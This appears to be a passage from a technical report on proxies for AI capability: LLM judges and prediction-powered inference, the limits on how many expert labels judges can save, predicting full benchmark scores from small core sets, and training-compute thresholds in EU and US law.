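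On average the method gives the true score however bad the judge is, but the correction is noisy. For model B, the variance of a single expert score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, while the variance of the difference between the expert and judge scores is 0.19, four times as large. With 200 expert labels, the method's estimate would be no more precise than the plain average of 50, so an evaluator would do better to average the expert labels and ignore this judge.

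The remedy is to give the judge less weight. With a weight λ on the judge and unlimited judge scores, the variance of the estimate is Var(s − λs̃)/n. The best weight is λ = Cov(s, s̃)/Var(s̃), and putting it in gives

Var(θ̂) = (1 − ρ²) × Var(s)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and the true score. Var(s)/n is the variance from expert labels alone, so the judge makes each label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. With ρ = 0.5, that is 1.33. With ρ = 0.9, it is 5.3.

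For model B, the judge passes 80 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and it fails 15 correct answers and no wrong ones. The correlation is

ρ = (0.80 − 0.95 × 0.85) / √(0.0475 × 0.1275) ≈ −0.10

The saving factor is therefore about 1.01, so 100 expert labels plus unlimited judge scores are worth about 101 expert labels. Model A's factor is the same. When a model gets right everything the judge gets right, and the judge passes all of the model's mistakes, the factor cannot exceed 1.125.

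Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat weighted PPI on the same data if it treats the judge as a black box and doesn't model which questions the judge is more likely to get wrong. A related estimator corrects full benchmark scores that were predicted from a core set.

### The factor-of-two limit

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues shows that if a judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the true score of the model it is judging, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the saving factor is at most 2. For tasks with two possible answers, this condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model.

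This is because a strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes at least as many can't identify them accurately. Model B gives 5 wrong answers in 100. Suppose a better judge is wrong about only 5 of those 100 answers, so that its agreement rate of 95% equals B's true score. The judge is most useful if it catches all 5 of B's mistakes and its own 5 errors are good answers that it fails. Even then, half of the answers it fails are correct. The squared correlation is 0.47 and the saving factor is 1.9.

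The cap rises gradually as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model has a cap of 4, and one that makes a tenth as many has a cap of 20.

A factor of 2 is still useful because it halves the cost of expert labels. But a laboratory that needs 1,000 expert labels to measure a new model precisely enough would still need at least 500, even with a million judge scores. The same limit applies to cheap labels from crowdworkers if their majority vote is less accurate than the new model.

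### The limit on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving factor for several judges and models on MMLU, again using the judge's answers as the key. It was below 2, often well below, except when the flagship models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, which is somewhat weaker than GPT-4.

The MT-Bench analysis used the original votes, with the majority of experts as the ground truth and GPT-4 as the judge. The saving factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. The theorem alone doesn't explain this, because a model's score here is its win rate, which can easily be lower than GPT-4's agreement rate of around 85%. But 85% agreement wouldn't give a large saving anyway. For a model that wins half its comparisons, a judge with 85% agreement and errors equally common in both directions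 has a correlation of 0.7 with the ground truth, so the saving factor is 1/(1 − 0.49) = 1.96. Under the same conditions, a factor of 10 would require about 97% agreement.

To account for the judge's uncertainty, Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each option instead of a single answer per question. This raised the factor consistently, but only a little. The factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker.

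They also looked at each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, in case a judge that was weaker overall was much stronger in some of them. The factor was below 2 in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but it exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

Earlier attempts to save labels had similar results. In 2018, Arun Chaganty and colleagues applied essentially the same correction to automatic metrics for text and saved only about 10% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues report that with newer judges, the gain has rarely exceeded 50% and has never reached 100%.

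### Judges trained on older models' answers

Instead of using a general-purpose model as a judge, many developers train a smaller model on examples of good and bad answers. This model is cheaper to run and can be less prone to the known biases. Its training examples came from the models available at the time, which limits the range of models it is validated for.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well these judges evaluate stronger models. They had nine open models attempt olympiad-style maths problems 20 times each, then split the models into weak and strong groups by success rate. The four weak models solved 17–26% of the problems and the five strong ones 42–50%. The weak models were mostly older, but one, Ministral 8B, was released a month after two of the strong ones.

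Next they built pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style. The weak and strong test sets used the same questions.

They trained three judges, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B, in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate correct verdicts and the reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for them. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer GPT-4o's correct verdicts to its incorrect ones. The third method combines SFT and DPO. A judge got credit for a pair of answers only if it chose the correct one in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

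All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on strong models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The table gives the accuracies for the combined recipe, in per cent.

| Judge | Untrained, on weak answers | Untrained, on strong answers | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
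|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

The untrained judges also did worse on strong answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. The trained judges' losses of 0.9 to 6.2 points therefore don't measure how outdated their training was. The gain from retraining, which averaged 4.1 points, is better evidence because it comes from comparing two judges on the same pairs. The gains were smallest with supervised fine-tuning alone.

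The outdated judges were still much better than untrained ones. The Mistral judge trained on weak answers was less accurate on answers from stronger models, but it scored 65% on them, compared with 38% before training.

Judges generalized better from strong answers to weak ones than the reverse. On weak answers, judges trained on strong answers did almost as well as those trained on weak answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher. A developer who retrains a judge on answers from new models can therefore usually keep using it on answers from older models.

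Singh and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute than retraining, giving judges trained on weak answers one more pass of DPO on strong answers. They conclude that this adapts a judge well, but it raised accuracy on strong answers by only 3.3 points for the Llama judge and 0.7 for Mistral, and not at all for Ministral. Training from scratch on strong answers had raised it by 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 points. The Mistral and Ministral judges became more even across weak and strong answers mainly because they got worse on the weak ones.

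Judges had at least as much trouble with new questions as with new models. On questions not in their training data, they did worse in 17 of 18 comparisons, by an average of nearly 5 points and at most 10.2. A judge validated on familiar questions may therefore be less accurate on a new benchmark, even if the models it judges haven't changed.

The effects were smaller outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that covers many subjects, judges trained on weak answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong ones, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points.

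The "newer" models in the study were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, not frontier models, and the best of them solved half of the maths problems. The gap between the weak and strong models was also modest compared with several years of progress, so a judge used for that long could have larger losses. But the judges were small, and larger ones may hold up better, although Mistral 24B did not consistently lose less than the two smaller judges.

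### Making the judge's task easier

The factor-of-two limit assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier. For example, checking a solution to an equation takes one substitution, even though finding it may take pages of work. Suppose a judge caught all 5 of model B's wrong answers and wrongly rejected only 1 of its 95 correct ones. Each expert label would then be worth 5.7 labels, even if the judge couldn't have solved the problems itself.

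Judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked directly but judged wrongly because the answers it was marking misled it. They ran a small test with ten maths questions, showing the answers in both orders for 20 trials in all, and GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them. This fell to 6 when they told GPT-4 to solve the problem before marking, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem separately and then showed it that solution as a reference answer.

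The reference answers in this test were GPT-4's own, so they can help only with problems that GPT-4 can solve. A stronger model will stand out most on the problems GPT-4 can't solve, and references for those have to come from an expert or another trusted source. This still saves work compared with giving each model's answers ground-truth labels, because an expert writes one reference per question and can reuse it for every future model.

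Reference answers work best where a question has one correct answer. In open-ended writing, an excellent answer may look nothing like the reference. The reference can also be worse than the answer being judged, as some human translations were in the 2025 results.

Tools could make judging easier in a similar way. A judge that can run a calculation or look up a source may be able to verify an answer it could not have produced. But tools would help only with the parts of an answer they can check, so judging an essay's style or usefulness would still depend on the judge's own ability.

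Developers can also train a specialised judge if they have plenty of labelled examples, which Dorner and colleagues mention as another exception. Singh and colleagues got large improvements from such training, but their judges did best when trained on examples from models like the ones under test. A developer may therefore need many new labels just when a new model arrives and labels are scarce.

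### Using what is known about the judge's errors

PPI assumes nothing about the judge and has to estimate the judge's bias afresh for each model. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) ask how much an evaluator gains by knowing roughly how often the judge is wrong. Their method jointly estimates the model's failure rate, how often the judge flags real failures, and how often it flags acceptable answers, restricting both of the judge's rates to a plausible range.

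If an evaluator knew the two rates exactly, the value of an expert label would no longer be capped at 1/(1 − ρ²). Each expert label would be worth 1 + (N/n)ρ² labels, where N/n is the number of judge scores per expert label. This value would keep growing as the judge scored more answers. With ρ² = 0.5 and 100 judge scores per expert label, each expert label would be worth 51 labels instead of about 2.

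But these error rates are specific to a particular judge and a particular model, so applying rates measured on old models to a new one is itself an extrapolation. The judge in the example passes all of the wrong answers from both models, but it passes 80 of A's 85 correct answers (94%) and only 80 of B's 95 (84%). An evaluator who measured these rates on model A and used them to correct B's score of 85 would calculate an impossible true score of 255%.

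Shen and colleagues avoid this by estimating the ranges from expert labels on the new model. Their estimate has a small bias but varies less from sample to sample. In their tests, the method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with PPI and similar methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

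These savings are useful but modest, and they come from easy conditions. In the main tests, Llama 3.1 8B judged a model with half a billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B judged Alpaca 7B. Each judge was at least ten times the size of the model it judged, which is the reverse of the situation at the frontier.

### How the judges of 2026 perform

Some of the faults that Zheng and colleagues found have become much smaller. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports on 541,000 judgments made by 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. All 21 showed very little preference for longer answers, unlike the judges in studies from 2023. Preference for an answer's position was more persistent. Some judges gave highly consistent verdicts when they saw the same comparison again, yet were strongly biased by the order of the answers.

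The same study found that raw agreement made all 21 judges look better than they were. It corrected for chance using Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a choice between two equally likely winners, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.70. The study's corrected figures were 33 to 41 points lower than the raw ones. Judges' rankings also shifted by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so the best judge for one kind of task may be a poor choice for another.

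MT-Bench has become a weak test of judges. *Reliability without Validity* reports that JudgeBench, a newer benchmark, separated judges 4.5 times as sharply as MT-Bench did. A high score on MT-Bench is therefore little evidence that a new judge can tell current models' answers apart.

Results are better on simpler tasks. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) finds that several models with at least 32 billion parameters, and a few smaller ones, closely match human judgments on basic questions of quality and security. The best reached an F1 score of about 96%. The paper advises using specialised judges only for the tasks they were built for. It also warns that models with safety training may refuse to judge harmful content, which makes them unsuitable for some safety tests.

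A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability, alongside accuracy and bias. If the judges are all weaker than the new model and share the same misconceptions, a majority vote will mark the new model down just as a single judge would.

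The 2025 translation results give some evidence that a judge can evaluate models stronger than itself, since GPT-4.1 ranked the systems well and they included the top-rated Gemini 2.5 Pro. But most pairs of those systems probably differed in quality much more than two competing frontier models do.

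## Predicting a full benchmark score from a few questions

A judge makes it cheaper to mark answers, but someone still has to run the new model on every question, which can cost more than the marking. One model with 176 billion parameters needed 4,200 GPU hours to complete HELM, a widely used suite of benchmarks. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict a model's score on thousands of questions by running it on perhaps 50. The predicted score is the proxy, and the full benchmark score is the target quantity.

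This proxy is unusually easy to check, because running the remaining questions gives the true score. Public leaderboards hold the answers of hundreds of models to every question. A researcher can hide most of one model's answers, predict its score, and compare the prediction with the actual score. The researcher can also simulate the arrival of a stronger model by choosing which models to hide.

### Choosing the questions and predicting the score

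Most methods use past models' answers twice, first to pick the core set and then to fit the formula that predicts the full score.

Anchor Points, a method by Rajan Vivek and colleagues, groups questions that past models tended to answer alike and takes one representative from the middle of each group. For example, a benchmark of 1,000 questions might fall into groups of 500, 300 and 200. If a new model gets the representatives of the two larger groups right and the third wrong, its estimated score is 80%. In practice there are many more groups, but the estimate always relies on the new model treating the questions within a group alike. The group of 200 might contain the questions that no past model could answer. If a stronger model answers 120 of them correctly, the group should add 12 points to its score, but the estimate adds either 0 or 20, depending on whether the model gets the representative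 right.

tinyBenchmarks, by Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues, uses item response theory, a standard tool in the design of school and aptitude tests. In the simplest version, each AI model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty β and a number α for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−αθ + β))

With α = 1 and β = 2, a model of ability 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly, a model of ability 2 has a 50% chance, and a model of ability 4 has an 88% chance.

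1. Estimate α and β for every question from the past models' answers.
2. Group questions with similar values and take one from each group as the core set.
3. Run the new model on the core set and find the ability θ that best fits its answers.
4. Use θ to predict the new model's chance of success on every other question, and average these predictions with its real results on the core set.

This version is called P-IRT. A refinement called GP-IRT takes a weighted average of the P-IRT estimate and an anchor-point estimate.

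A much simpler method picks the questions at random and fits a regression. The regression gives each question a weight, chosen so that the weighted sums of past models' results come as close as possible to their full scores. The usual choice is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a formula with 50 weights fitted to only about 60 past models would mostly capture chance patterns.

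### Eleven methods on similar and on stronger models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. The benchmarks included questions on maths, law and medicine, several older language tests, and the ImageNet photographs. Each had 277 to 50,000 questions and results from 83 to 448 models. In the main experiments, each method used a new model's results on only 50 questions.

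They divided the models into past and new ones in two ways. In the random split, three quarters of the models, chosen at random, served as past models and the rest as new ones, so the two groups were similar. In the strength split, the weakest half served as past models and the strongest 30% as new ones. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with the methods ordered by their error on the strength split.

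| Method | How it estimates the full score | Random split, 50 questions | Strength split, 50 questions | Strength split, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW | Average of a random sample, with a correction explained below | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random sample mean | Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| GP-IRT | Item response model combined with anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
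| P-IRT | Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Anchor points, weighted | Average weighted by group size | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Double-Optimize | Questions and regression weights optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Random-Search-Learn | Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, predictor | Regression on the anchor questions | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
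| Random-Sampling-Learn | Regression on one random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| PCA | Missing results filled in from a few common patterns | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Lasso | Regression that drops most questions | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

On the random split, regression on a random sample cut the error by an average of 37% compared with the plain sample mean. GP-IRT, which took far longer to fit, cut it by 30%. Searching through 10,000 samples for the best one increased the reduction only to 42%, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of questions matters much less than the prediction formula.

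On the strength split, the same regression had three times the error of the plain mean. The search over 10,000 samples, which was the most accurate method on similar models, did worse than the plain mean on all 19 benchmarks. An evaluator who picked a method by its accuracy on similar models would therefore have picked one of the worst for a stronger model.

GP-IRT did much better, perhaps because its ability scale has no upper limit and because part of its estimate is an average of the new model's own results. But on stronger models, its error was no lower than the plain mean's.

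### Why regression underrates a strong model

Most of the regression's error on the strength split is bias, a consistent error that a larger sample does not average away. Random error from the choice of questions shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many questions should halve it. Going from 50 questions to 200 cut the plain mean's error on the strength split from 4.6 points to 2.0, and the regression's error on the random split from 2.9 to 1.5. On the strength split, the regression's error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1.

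An invented example shows where such a bias can come from. The past models average 50% on a benchmark, and their true scores have a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. A sample of 50 questions adds noise with a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. When a past model scores well above 50% on the sample, some of that is usually luck, so the most accurate rule for these models moves each sample score part of the way back to the average. The best slope is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance:

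slope = 75 / (75 + 50) = 0.6

A new model has a true score of 90%, and it also gets 90% on the sample. The rule predicts

50 + 0.6 × (90 − 50) = 74%

The prediction is 16 points too low because the rule treats most of a very high score as luck, which was reasonable for the past models but is wrong for this one. The plain sample mean makes no such adjustment, and for a model at 90% it would typically be off by only 3 or 4 points.

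In this simple example, a larger sample would bring the slope closer to 1 and remove most of the bias. But real regressions give each question its own weight. Ridge regression gives a weight of zero to any question that every past model failed, because that question can't explain why some of them scored higher than others. If a stronger model answers it correctly, the model's predicted score doesn't rise. Adding more questions of this kind doesn't reduce the error, which may be why it stayed so high with 200 questions.

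Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction. Bowyer and colleagues plotted predicted scores against true ones for their regression method (introduced in section 1) and found that, as in the example, it tended to predict too low for the best models and too high for the worst. They advise against using the method's core sets on models much better or worse than those it was fitted on, since such a model might pass or fail every core-set question.

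### Similarity to past models

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether prediction errors were larger for models that behaved unlike the past ones. They compared each new model with each past model by measuring the share of questions that both got right or both got wrong. They then used the same formula as Cohen's kappa to correct this share for the agreement expected from the two models' scores if their mistakes were unrelated. A new model's similarity index is the average of these corrected values over all past models.

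They then compared the index with the prediction error, after dividing each error by the standard deviation of the model's results on single questions, because a score near 100% is easier to estimate from a sample than one near 50%. For nearly every method except the plain sample mean, less similar models tended to have larger errors. The relationship was consistent but not strong. With regression on a random sample, the correlation between the index and the error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

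The index partly measures how strong a model is. A model that scores 90% and a past model that scores 50% would agree on 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50% of the questions by chance. Even if the stronger model gets right everything the weaker one does, they agree on at most 60% of the questions, so their similarity cannot exceed (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the past model scores 80%, the limit is about 0.62. A low index can therefore mean either that a model makes unusual mistakes or that it makes fewer mistakes than past models.

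### Why AIPW still works

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method in the comparison that beat the plain sample mean on stronger models. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from other areas of statistics. It is closely related to prediction-powered inference, the correction for biased judges in the previous section, but it uses past models' results instead of a judge's verdicts.

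The method draws questions at random and runs the new model on them. It then fits a regression that uses which past models got a question right to predict whether the new model will. As with a judge, the estimate of the full score is the average prediction over the whole benchmark, plus the average difference between the real and predicted results on the sample.

Suppose the new model's true score is 90%, but it gets 86% on the sample because the sample happens to be a little harder than the benchmark. A predictor can help even if its predictions are far too low. If it predicts 72% on the whole benchmark and 69% on the sample, the 3-point gap indicates that the sample is harder, and the estimate is 72 + (86 − 69) = 89%. The predictor's underestimation cancels out because it affects both averages.

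The regressions that failed used past models as training examples, so they had to extrapolate to a stronger model. AIPW's regression instead uses questions sampled at random from the benchmark as its examples, so predicting the rest is interpolation however strong the new model is. With a large enough sample, the estimate approaches the true score even if the past models are a poor guide, though they then do little to reduce the number of questions needed.

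On the strength split, AIPW beat the plain mean on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but by an average of only 12.6% with 50 questions. An evaluator would gain about as much by asking 65 random questions instead of 50. With 200 questions, the advantage fell to 2.3%, partly because 200 questions are a large share of some benchmarks.

On the random split, AIPW was roughly as accurate as the plain mean with twice as many questions. The saving depends on how well the past models predict which questions the new one gets right, and their predictions are worse for a model unlike them. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 photographs had a lower average error than the plain mean with 100, but a higher error for the models least like the past ones.

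Zhang and colleagues recommend AIPW but add that simply sampling more questions can be competitive. Their averages don't support their claim that twice as many random questions beat every other method even among similar models. The plain mean had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the two regressions on random samples had errors of 2.7 and 2.9 with 50. The claim does hold among stronger models, where doubling the sample cut the error to 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW.

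### A second test on the same leaderboard

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the strength split on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They used data that Zhang and colleagues had processed, so their test checks the analysis but adds no new models. Their core sets were much larger, with 54 to about 1,200 questions, a tenth of each benchmark. Each method learned from 30 past models, which came from the weakest half in one version, as before, and from the weakest 70% in another. The second version was easier because the past models' scores reached those of the new ones.

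mRMR++ is the paper's own method, with a regression that can also use pairs of questions. Search is the regression on the best of 10,000 random samples. The last two columns give the share of pairs of new models that each method put in the wrong order.

| Method | Error, similar models | Error, trained on weakest 70% | Error, trained on weakest half | Wrong order, similar models | Wrong order, trained on weakest half |
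|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 8% | 24% |
| Search | 1.9 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 11% | 27% |
| Anchor points | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 13% | 16% |
| GP-IRT | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 10% | 13% |
| Random sample mean | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 12% | 12% |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 12% | 12% |

The main result holds up, with regression methods the most accurate on similar models and the least accurate on stronger ones. Closing the gap between the past and new models' scores reduced the errors but did not remove them. The advantage of AIPW is less certain here, because its confidence interval overlapped with the plain mean's on every measure.

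The regressions also put strong models in the wrong order, which a bias that affected them all equally would not cause. mRMR++ misordered 8% of pairs among similar models and 24% among stronger ones. The narrower range of scores among the top models explains little of this, since the plain mean ordered them almost as well as it ordered the full range. Anchor points had large errors in predicted scores but lost much less accuracy in ordering.

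The two studies got different results for anchor points. The weighted version had an error of 5.6 points on Zhang and colleagues' strength split, compared with 9.0 in Bowyer and colleagues' study. Bowyer and colleagues used fewer past models and grouped the questions differently, and either difference could explain the gap. They also found more benefit in choosing questions carefully, since mRMR++ beat the search over random samples on similar models, though not on stronger ones.

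### Does it matter whether a model is newer or stronger?

Bowyer and colleagues tested predictions for models that were new to the method but no stronger than the models it was fitted on. They removed one model family at a time, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, from the past models and predicted its members' scores. The remaining past models still covered the full range of scores.

Excluding other members of a model's family from the past models hardly changed the errors. The average error of mRMR++ stayed at 1.5 points, and GP-IRT's rose from 1.8 to 2.1. Anchor points had the largest increase, from 3.4 to 4.2. Most methods also ranked models slightly less accurately. These increases are small compared with the errors of 7 to 10 points for stronger models, which suggests that most of the added error comes from predicting models stronger than the past ones, and little from an unfamiliar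 developer.

A Qwen model may have much in common with a Llama model from the same year, even though they belong to different families. The tinyBenchmarks paper also split its models by release date to test its method. However, release date explained only about half of the variation in strength in Zhu's leaderboard data, so many later models fall within the range of earlier ones. Accurate predictions under a date split would therefore show that a method works for later models, but not that it works for a model stronger than all earlier ones. The same limit applies to BenchPress's fairly accurate predictions for later models.

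These experiments also provide no direct evidence about frontier models. The best model in a similar set of 470 from the Open LLM Leaderboard scored 59% on MMLU-Pro and 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, far below today's frontier. However, the strength split was harder than what a developer would normally face, because a developer would have results from the previous best models and not just from the weakest half. On ImageNet, when Zhang and colleagues used only past models with less than 80% accuracy, regression still worked well for new models similar to these and got worse as the new models' accuracy rose further above 80%. Predictions could therefore be only modestly worse for a model that is only slightly better than the previous best.

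### How many questions it takes to separate two models

Even among similar models, a small core set may not show which of two models with close scores is better. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured this limit in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* They sorted pairs of models by the gap between their full benchmark scores, then found the smallest gap at which a core set ranked the better model first at least 80% of the time. They called this gap the minimum detectable ability difference.

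They tested four ways of choosing questions and two kinds of random sampling on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They divided the models into past and new at random, so they were testing interpolation. Most of the results come from methods trained on data from 300 past models.

With 10 questions from MMLU, random sampling could detect a gap of 20 points between models, and tinyBenchmarks could detect a gap of 12.5. No method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, or less than 6 points apart on BIG-bench Hard. The anchor points method did best with 10 questions, but it improved little as more questions were selected. With 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, nearly half of its groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth held half the benchmark, so a few questions had to represent many others.

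Carefully selecting questions stopped helping at about 250 questions on the three larger benchmarks. At that size, every method could detect a gap of 2 points or less, and random sampling was about as good as the other methods.

Models of the same size are harder to tell apart because their scores are close. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, no method could detect a gap of less than 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were closer than that. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could only detect gaps of at least 2 points, which left 21% of the pairs unresolved.

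Frontier models pose the same problem. If two models get different results on a fifth of the questions and their true scores are 2 points apart, an evaluator needs about 350 random questions for an 80% chance of ranking them correctly. A 1-point gap requires about 1,400. To do as well with a core set of 50 questions, the evaluator would need a very accurate prediction formula, and prediction formulas are least accurate for models stronger than those they were fitted to.

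### Methods that rely less on past models

Several newer methods try to reduce this dependence. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and lists transfer to newer and more capable models among the field's open problems.

TailoredBench first runs the new model on a small shared set of questions, then finds the past models that behaved most like it. It uses those models to choose further questions and to predict the new model's results on the rest. Since errors rise as similarity falls, dropping the least similar models should help. But a model stronger than all its predecessors has no close match, and the most similar past models may be too weak to help predict which of the hardest questions it can answer.

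EffiEval does not use past results. It uses information about the questions themselves to choose a set that covers the benchmark well, and reports the plain average on that set, so no formula can pull a strong model's score towards the average of older models. The chosen questions can still be easier or harder overall than the full benchmark. Unlike the error of a random sample, the resulting error has no known distribution from which to calculate a margin. As Ling and colleagues point out, such a score may describe performance on a new, shorter test rather than on the full benchmark.

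Other methods still draw questions at random but pick more informative ones more often, then give them less weight in the average. As long as the evaluator knows each question's chance of selection, the average still estimates the full score, however strong the new model is. The estimate is noisier when those chances are very uneven.

Adaptive tests choose each question based on the model's previous answers, so a strong model soon gets harder questions instead of ones it is sure to answer correctly. However, most of these tests estimate each question's difficulty from past models' results, and that difficulty can change for newer models.

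Ling and colleagues also recommend testing shortened benchmarks on newly released models and refreshing them when they stop working well. In the invented example above, a rule fitted on past models averaging 50% predicted 74% for a model that scores 90%. If the evaluator refitted the rule on recent models averaging 85%, it would predict 88% with a slope of 0.6, and 85% even with a slope of zero.

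Refitting requires running several strong models on the full benchmark, which a core set is meant to avoid. But developers often run the full benchmark anyway for the results they publish. They can then use the core set to compare versions of a model during training, when scores usually stay close to those of models already in the data.

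## Training compute and small-scale experiments as predictors of capability

A core set is useful only once there is a model to answer its questions. A developer planning a training run, or a government deciding which models to supervise, needs an estimate of capability earlier. One proxy available in advance is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Another is the performance of much smaller models trained in the same way.

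### Why compute came to stand for capability

For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training software uses about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, and the later Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, which took about 7.2 × 10²³. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that the two models perform about equally well, although Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters.

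Trust in compute as a predictor comes mainly from scaling laws. The most widely used form, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms shrink as the number of parameters N and the amount of data D grow. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the exponents α and β by fitting the formula to models already trained. If a developer splits its compute C optimally between parameters and data, the excess loss L − E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If both exponents are 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the excess loss by about 29%.

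Loss falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude of training compute, but benchmark scores often don't follow it. Suppose that more training raises the probability a model gives to the correct answer of a multiple-choice question from 30% to 40%, and the probability of one wrong answer from 20% to 45%. The model now picks the wrong answer, even though it gives the correct one a higher probability than before. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* identifies such changes in the probabilities of wrong answers as a major reason scores are harder to predict than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

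### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act originally regulated AI systems according to their use. According to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025), lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, with compute thresholds, after ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the legislative process. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

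Compute has practical advantages for regulators. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a threshold can trigger an audit before the model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden on industry is small, because only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

In the United States, a 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main state threshold, in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the same. The act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models above that threshold, counting later fine-tuning, and puts its heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that preceded the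 law, calls thresholds imperfect because most risks rise gradually while a threshold draws a sharp line.

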